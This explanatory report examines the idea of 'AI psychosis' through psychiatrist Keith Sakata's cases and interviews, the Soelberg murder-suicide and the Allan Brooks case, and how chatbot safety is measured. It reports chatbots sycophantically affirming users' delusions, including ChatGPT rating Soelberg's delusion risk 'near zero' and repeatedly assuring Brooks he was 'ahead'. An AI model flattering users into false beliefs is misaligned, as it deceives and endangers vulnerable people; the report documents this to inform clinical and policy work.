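Sakata told Business Insider that he uses "AI psychosis" although it isn't a clinical term, because "we really just don't have the words for what we're seeing". Sarma objects to the name because it implies a cause. Other clinicians object to the word "psychosis" because many of the people in these stories have delusions without the hallucinations or disorganized thinking that usually accompany them in psychosis. *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder* (O'Toole, 2025), a post to a mailing list on American English, cites a September 2025 WIRED article headlined "AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All", in which James MacCabe of King's College London called psychosis "a misnomer" and proposed "AI delusional disorder".

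Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Sakata counts delusions as evidence of psychosis, and psychiatric manuals class delusional disorder among the psychotic disorders. MacCabe's criticism probably applies better to people in news stories than to Sakata's patients, who were ill enough to be hospitalized. But Sakata hasn't said how many of them had symptoms besides delusions. The term "AI delusional disorder" also has problems. The American manual requires delusions to last at least a month for a diagnosis of delusional disorder, which would exclude some of the fastest cases, and the name still puts AI first.

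John Torous, the Harvard psychiatrist behind MindBench.ai, doubts that the label describes a single condition. He told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that what doctors see in emergency departments and clinics "seems very different" from what the press describes. In a paper in *The Lancet*, he and two co-authors argue that the label covers several distinct phenomena, which they classify by the role AI plays in the patient's delusions. Sakata's twelve cases may well include more than one of these phenomena. A patient whose mania led to all-night chats and a patient whose chatbot convinced him of a theory of physics would both fit the thread's first sentence, but their cases would need different explanations and perhaps different treatment.

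## Interviews and advice after the thread

Most of Sakata's known interviews took place within about a month of the thread. In them he added a little about his patients and gave a good deal of advice for doctors, families and AI companies. Reporters also began asking him about people he had never treated, including a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself.

### The interviews in order

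Sakata appeared on TBPN on August 13, 2025, where much of the conversation was about how companies could make chatbots safer. According to TBPN Digest, he also compared chatbots with psychedelic drugs, saying that people usually travel and prepare to take psychedelics but can download an AI companion in a moment. He said that about 30 percent of Claude users rely on it for emotional support, but the source of that figure is unknown. In a June 2025 analysis, Anthropic classed only 2.9 percent of Claude conversations as emotional, though the share of users could be much higher than the share of conversations.

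Later that month he gave Slow Boring a wider estimate, that 15 to 40 percent of users turn to chatbots for emotional or coping reasons. His range is so wide that it is best read as a guess. The same article cites a Common Sense Media survey in which almost an eighth of American teenagers had sought emotional or mental health support from chatbots, just below his range.

On August 28 he joined the anthropologist Webb Keane on Press Play, a program on California's KCRW radio. In *‘An almost divine quality’*, Brand (2025) presented their conversation as a response to several recent cases of users losing touch with reality. Around the same time, Sakata commented to The Wall Street Journal on the Connecticut killing.

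Sakata gave the most useful new detail about his patients in Science Vs' *AI Chatbots* (2025), a podcast episode released on September 11. He said many of them thought the chatbot was sentient or treated it as an "oracle". He also said all twelve had another risk factor for psychosis, such as not having slept.

Someone who talks to a chatbot all night loses sleep, which may then help bring on psychosis. In that case, poor sleep would be one way the chatbot did harm rather than a competing explanation. Sakata hasn't said how many of his patients were sleeping badly before they began using chatbots heavily.

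He also appeared that September on *White Coat, Black Art*, a medical program on Canada's public broadcaster, CBC, and was a guest on *The Oprah Podcast*. A search found no transcript of either interview and no date for the *Oprah* episode. His latest dated comments appeared in The Wall Street Journal and Medscape in December 2025.

### The Connecticut killing

On August 5, 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, and his mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, 83, dead in the house they shared. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide, according to Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man's Delusions*.

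Soelberg had posted videos of himself scrolling through his ChatGPT conversations. The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) draws on nearly 23 hours of them and 72 pages of police reports. Soelberg believed that people around him, including his mother, were spying on him and trying to kill him, and ChatGPT repeatedly agreed. When he claimed that his mother and a friend had put a drug in his car's air vents, it replied that it believed him. He asked it for a psychological assessment because he wanted an objective opinion, and it rated his risk of delusion "near zero".

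He also appears to have used ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from earlier chats into later ones, so the story of the conspiracy continued from one chat to the next. The model has a better chance of responding to a strange claim on its merits when a new chat starts without the old material.

Sakata reviewed Soelberg's social media accounts for the Journal. He called what he saw "par for the course for what psychosis tends to look like" and pointed to themes of persecution, messiah complexes and government conspiracies. He also gave the article his most quoted line, a general claim about psychosis rather than a finding about Soelberg: "Psychosis thrives when reality stops pushing back." He used nearly the same words on Science Vs.

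Futurism reported that Sakata had reviewed Soelberg's "chat history", which suggests more access than he had. The Wall Street Journal did not have the whole chat log, and Sakata saw only what Soelberg had chosen to make public. Soelberg was trying to prove a conspiracy, so he was likely to leave out replies that didn't support him.

Sakata had examined his own patients and could ask their families when the trouble began, but he had never met Soelberg. He could recognize a familiar pattern in the posts, though he couldn't tell how much the chatbot had contributed.

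The timeline doesn't settle that either. Police reports going back to 2018 describe alcoholism, threats and suicide attempts. Soelberg began posting about chatbots in October 2024, told an old friend that December that he had a "connection to the divine", and had increasingly delusional chats from May 2025. This fits Sakata's view that chatbots worsen existing problems, but it would also fit an illness that was getting worse anyway and showed up in the chats. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions and led him to kill his mother.

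### Allan Brooks

Interviewers also asked Sakata about Allan Brooks, a father of three from Cobourg, Ontario. On May 6, 2025, Brooks opened ChatGPT to help his eight-year-old son with a simple question. According to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), he became convinced over the next three weeks that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He spent 300 hours talking to the chatbot over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an AI-generated summary of press reports.

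When Brooks raised doubts, ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues in an article for a psychiatry podcast. One reply read, "You are not crazy. You are ahead," according to CBC's *How ChatGPT drove this man to psychosis* (2025). Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

It isn't obvious that Brooks was psychotic. He asked fifty times whether he was wrong, so he doesn't sound completely certain, and ChatGPT gave him very little contrary evidence to resist. He may just have had a false belief that his main source of information kept confirming.

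Brooks also had no previous mental illness, so he seems unlike the patients Sakata describes. But at 14 hours a day he can't have slept much, and if Sakata counts lost sleep as a risk factor, Brooks probably developed one. No transcript of Sakata's comments on Brooks turned up, so it isn't clear whether Sakata would explain the case this way.

### Advice for doctors and families

Sakata told Slow Boring that doctors should ask about AI use "the way we ask about alcohol or sleep". Doctors ask about those because drinking, alcohol withdrawal and disrupted sleep can all make psychosis worse. Asking about AI use doesn't assume that it explains the illness. A doctor who learns that a patient has been talking to a chatbot until dawn can ask to see the conversations and plan for when the patient goes home and opens the app again.

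This is probably his soundest recommendation. It takes a minute, carries little risk and is useful even if his theory is wrong and heavy use is only an early symptom. Most of the cases in the Vanderbilt study were first episodes of psychosis, so new patients may be the most important to ask.

What to do with the answer is less clear. Doctors have tested questionnaires for alcohol, with scores that tell them when to worry. They have nothing comparable for chatbots, though Karthik Sarma's group at UCSF is developing one. On Science Vs, Sakata suggested some questions that users can ask themselves:

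- Are you withdrawing from other people?
- Is daily life getting harder?
- Do you get irritated when you can't use AI?
- Have others said they are worried?

These resemble the questions doctors use to look for drinking problems. They may work well for dependence but are less likely to work for delusions, because a man who believes he has made a historic discovery may feel his life has never gone better and think his worried relatives don't understand the discovery.

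On TBPN, Sakata urged people to keep up human relationships as their main protection and to watch relatives for paranoia or disordered thinking. He said that if someone is in immediate danger, they should call 911, the US emergency number, or 988, the national suicide and crisis line.

Soelberg's case shows how hard this can be. The old friend, who had been trying to get him help, told him he didn't believe in the divine connection, and Soelberg ended the friendship. Soelberg lived with his mother, and people had called the police about him many times. Human contact gives a person somebody who can disagree, but a person with psychosis can take disagreement as evidence of a plot. Families can probably help more early on, while the person still has doubts, as Brooks did.

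### Advice for companies

Sakata gave companies three main recommendations on TBPN, drawing on his advisory work with Sunflower Sober. They should know why people use their product, plan for warning signs such as talk of self-harm, and direct users to therapists or other people instead of into longer conversations with the AI. He acknowledged that this is harder for a general chatbot. The needs of people using an addiction recovery app are roughly predictable, but the same person might ask ChatGPT for a recipe and about secret messages within an hour.

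Companies had often not planned for warning signs. On Science Vs, a Harvard Business School researcher described sending messages about self-harm, abuse and similar problems to five popular companion apps. A mental health expert rated 38 percent of the replies as risky. In one reply, the app suggested that a user thinking of self-harm talk to people with the same interest.

Referring users to human help also works only if the referral is for the right problem. OpenAI said ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. In the public chats, the Journal found that ChatGPT had suggested emergency services about his claim that he had been poisoned. Such a suggestion can confirm the delusion even if a company's statistics count it as a referral.

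Sakata's most technical proposal was a second AI system that would watch for abnormal conversations, such as one that had become less coherent over thousands of messages, and step in with a reality check. The second system would only have to judge whether something had gone wrong, without having to continue the conversation as the chatbot does.

Psychosis is hard to monitor for because it is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of users show such signs in a given week, or 70 in every 100,000. The monitor would flag 63 of them and about 1,000 other people, so roughly 94 percent of its alerts would be wrong. That may be acceptable if an alert only makes the chatbot more skeptical or prompts it to suggest a break, but it would be a poor basis for locking accounts or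 sending police to users' homes.

### Seat belts and bans

Sakata doesn't want to ban chatbots. "We don't ban cars because of crashes," he told Slow Boring. He wants AI made safer, as cars were with seat belts and rules. On TBPN he said that seat belts and drunk-driving laws came only after people understood how cars caused harm, and that he expected AI to follow the same path. He thinks chatbots help some people, and he understands why lonely people like something that seems kind and has endless patience.

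The comparison is useful because seat belts and drunk-driving laws work differently. A seat belt protects everyone without anyone having to predict who will crash, and making a chatbot less sycophantic for all users would work similarly. Drunk-driving laws target dangerous situations, as his monitoring system would.

The car comparison is weaker on evidence. Engineers can crash a car and measure what a seat belt does, and governments count road deaths, but nobody has comparable figures for chatbots and psychosis. Companies also replace their models every few months, so researchers may finish studying one after most people have stopped using it, a problem Sakata acknowledged. In the same interview he compared AI to cigarettes, which suggests a different policy, since governments try to make driving safer but mostly try to get people to stop smoking. He prefers the car comparison because he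 thinks chatbots can do some good.

Some evidence supports that view. In a Dartmouth trial, people with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders used a chatbot for four weeks, and their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. But the researchers had designed the chatbot for therapy, and beating a waiting list doesn't show that it is as good as a therapist. On TBPN, Sakata did not endorse AI as a stand-alone treatment.

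### What companies have changed

In late August 2025, OpenAI announced that it was scanning conversations for threats of violence against others, and that human reviewers could refer cases to the police, as Futurism reported. This resembles Sakata's second AI system, except that Sakata's looks for delusions. In the published chats, Soelberg mostly described himself as the victim. A system that looks for delusions might catch a man who thinks others are trying to kill him, even where a scan for threats could miss him.

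OpenAI was also starting to encourage people to take breaks from long conversations. In October it released an update to GPT-5 after consulting more than 170 mental health clinicians. It estimated that the new version gave unsatisfactory replies 65 to 80 percent less often in several kinds of sensitive conversation. Clinicians found that the new version gave 39 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar symptoms.

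These changes follow much of Sakata's advice, though there is no evidence that he influenced them. The 39 percent reduction is substantial, but the new model still gave about six bad replies for every ten from GPT-4o in conversations chosen to be hard. All the figures come from OpenAI, and they measure replies, not whether fewer people became delusional or went to hospital.

Leading AI companies don't deny that sycophancy can seriously harm people with mental health problems, according to a Georgetown Law policy brief that cites OpenAI's post about the October update. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) reports that psychologists were still pushing for safeguards for vulnerable users in September 2026.

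### When experts disagree

Figures like OpenAI's depend on clinicians being able to tell a good reply from a bad one. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) describes a test of this ability. Researchers wrote mental health messages like those users might send, collected 360 AI replies and asked three board-certified psychiatrists to rate them. The psychiatrists often disagreed, most of all about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage.

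The researchers interviewed the participants afterward and found that the differences came mostly from their training and approach to treatment. One approach puts immediate safety first, another emphasizes keeping the person engaged, and a third gives more weight to the person's culture. The team later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, whose ratings of safety, empathy and correctness were split almost evenly.

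Developers often handle disagreement by averaging the scores, which can produce a reply that nobody wanted. Suppose one psychiatrist gives 9 out of 10 to a reply that sends a suicidal user straight to a crisis line, and another gives it 2 because the user had only just started to talk. When the reply keeps the user talking instead, the first gives it 2 and the second gives it 9. Both replies average 5.5, so a vague reply that each psychiatrist scores 6 would beat them, although neither would choose it.

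The researchers recommend that companies publish how well their experts agreed and which clinical approach they used. They also want developers to model each approach separately, use it where it fits best, and have a person review cases with strong disagreement.

Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is, and the results probably don't apply equally to every reply. It is hard to think of a clinical approach that would favor telling Soelberg his risk of delusion was near zero, for example. OpenAI reported more agreement among its own clinicians, who gave the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. That is still far from consensus, since people choosing at random between two verdicts would agree about half the time.

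This matters for Sakata's work on safety benchmarks, because somebody has to decide which replies pass. His advice to steer users toward human help is close to the safety-first approach. Another psychiatrist might mark down a chatbot that keeps sending a lonely person elsewhere, if that person has nobody else to talk to. An outsider would need to know who scored the benchmarks he advised on, and how often the scorers agreed, to tell whether a high score means that a chatbot is safe or that its replies match one group of doctors' preferences.
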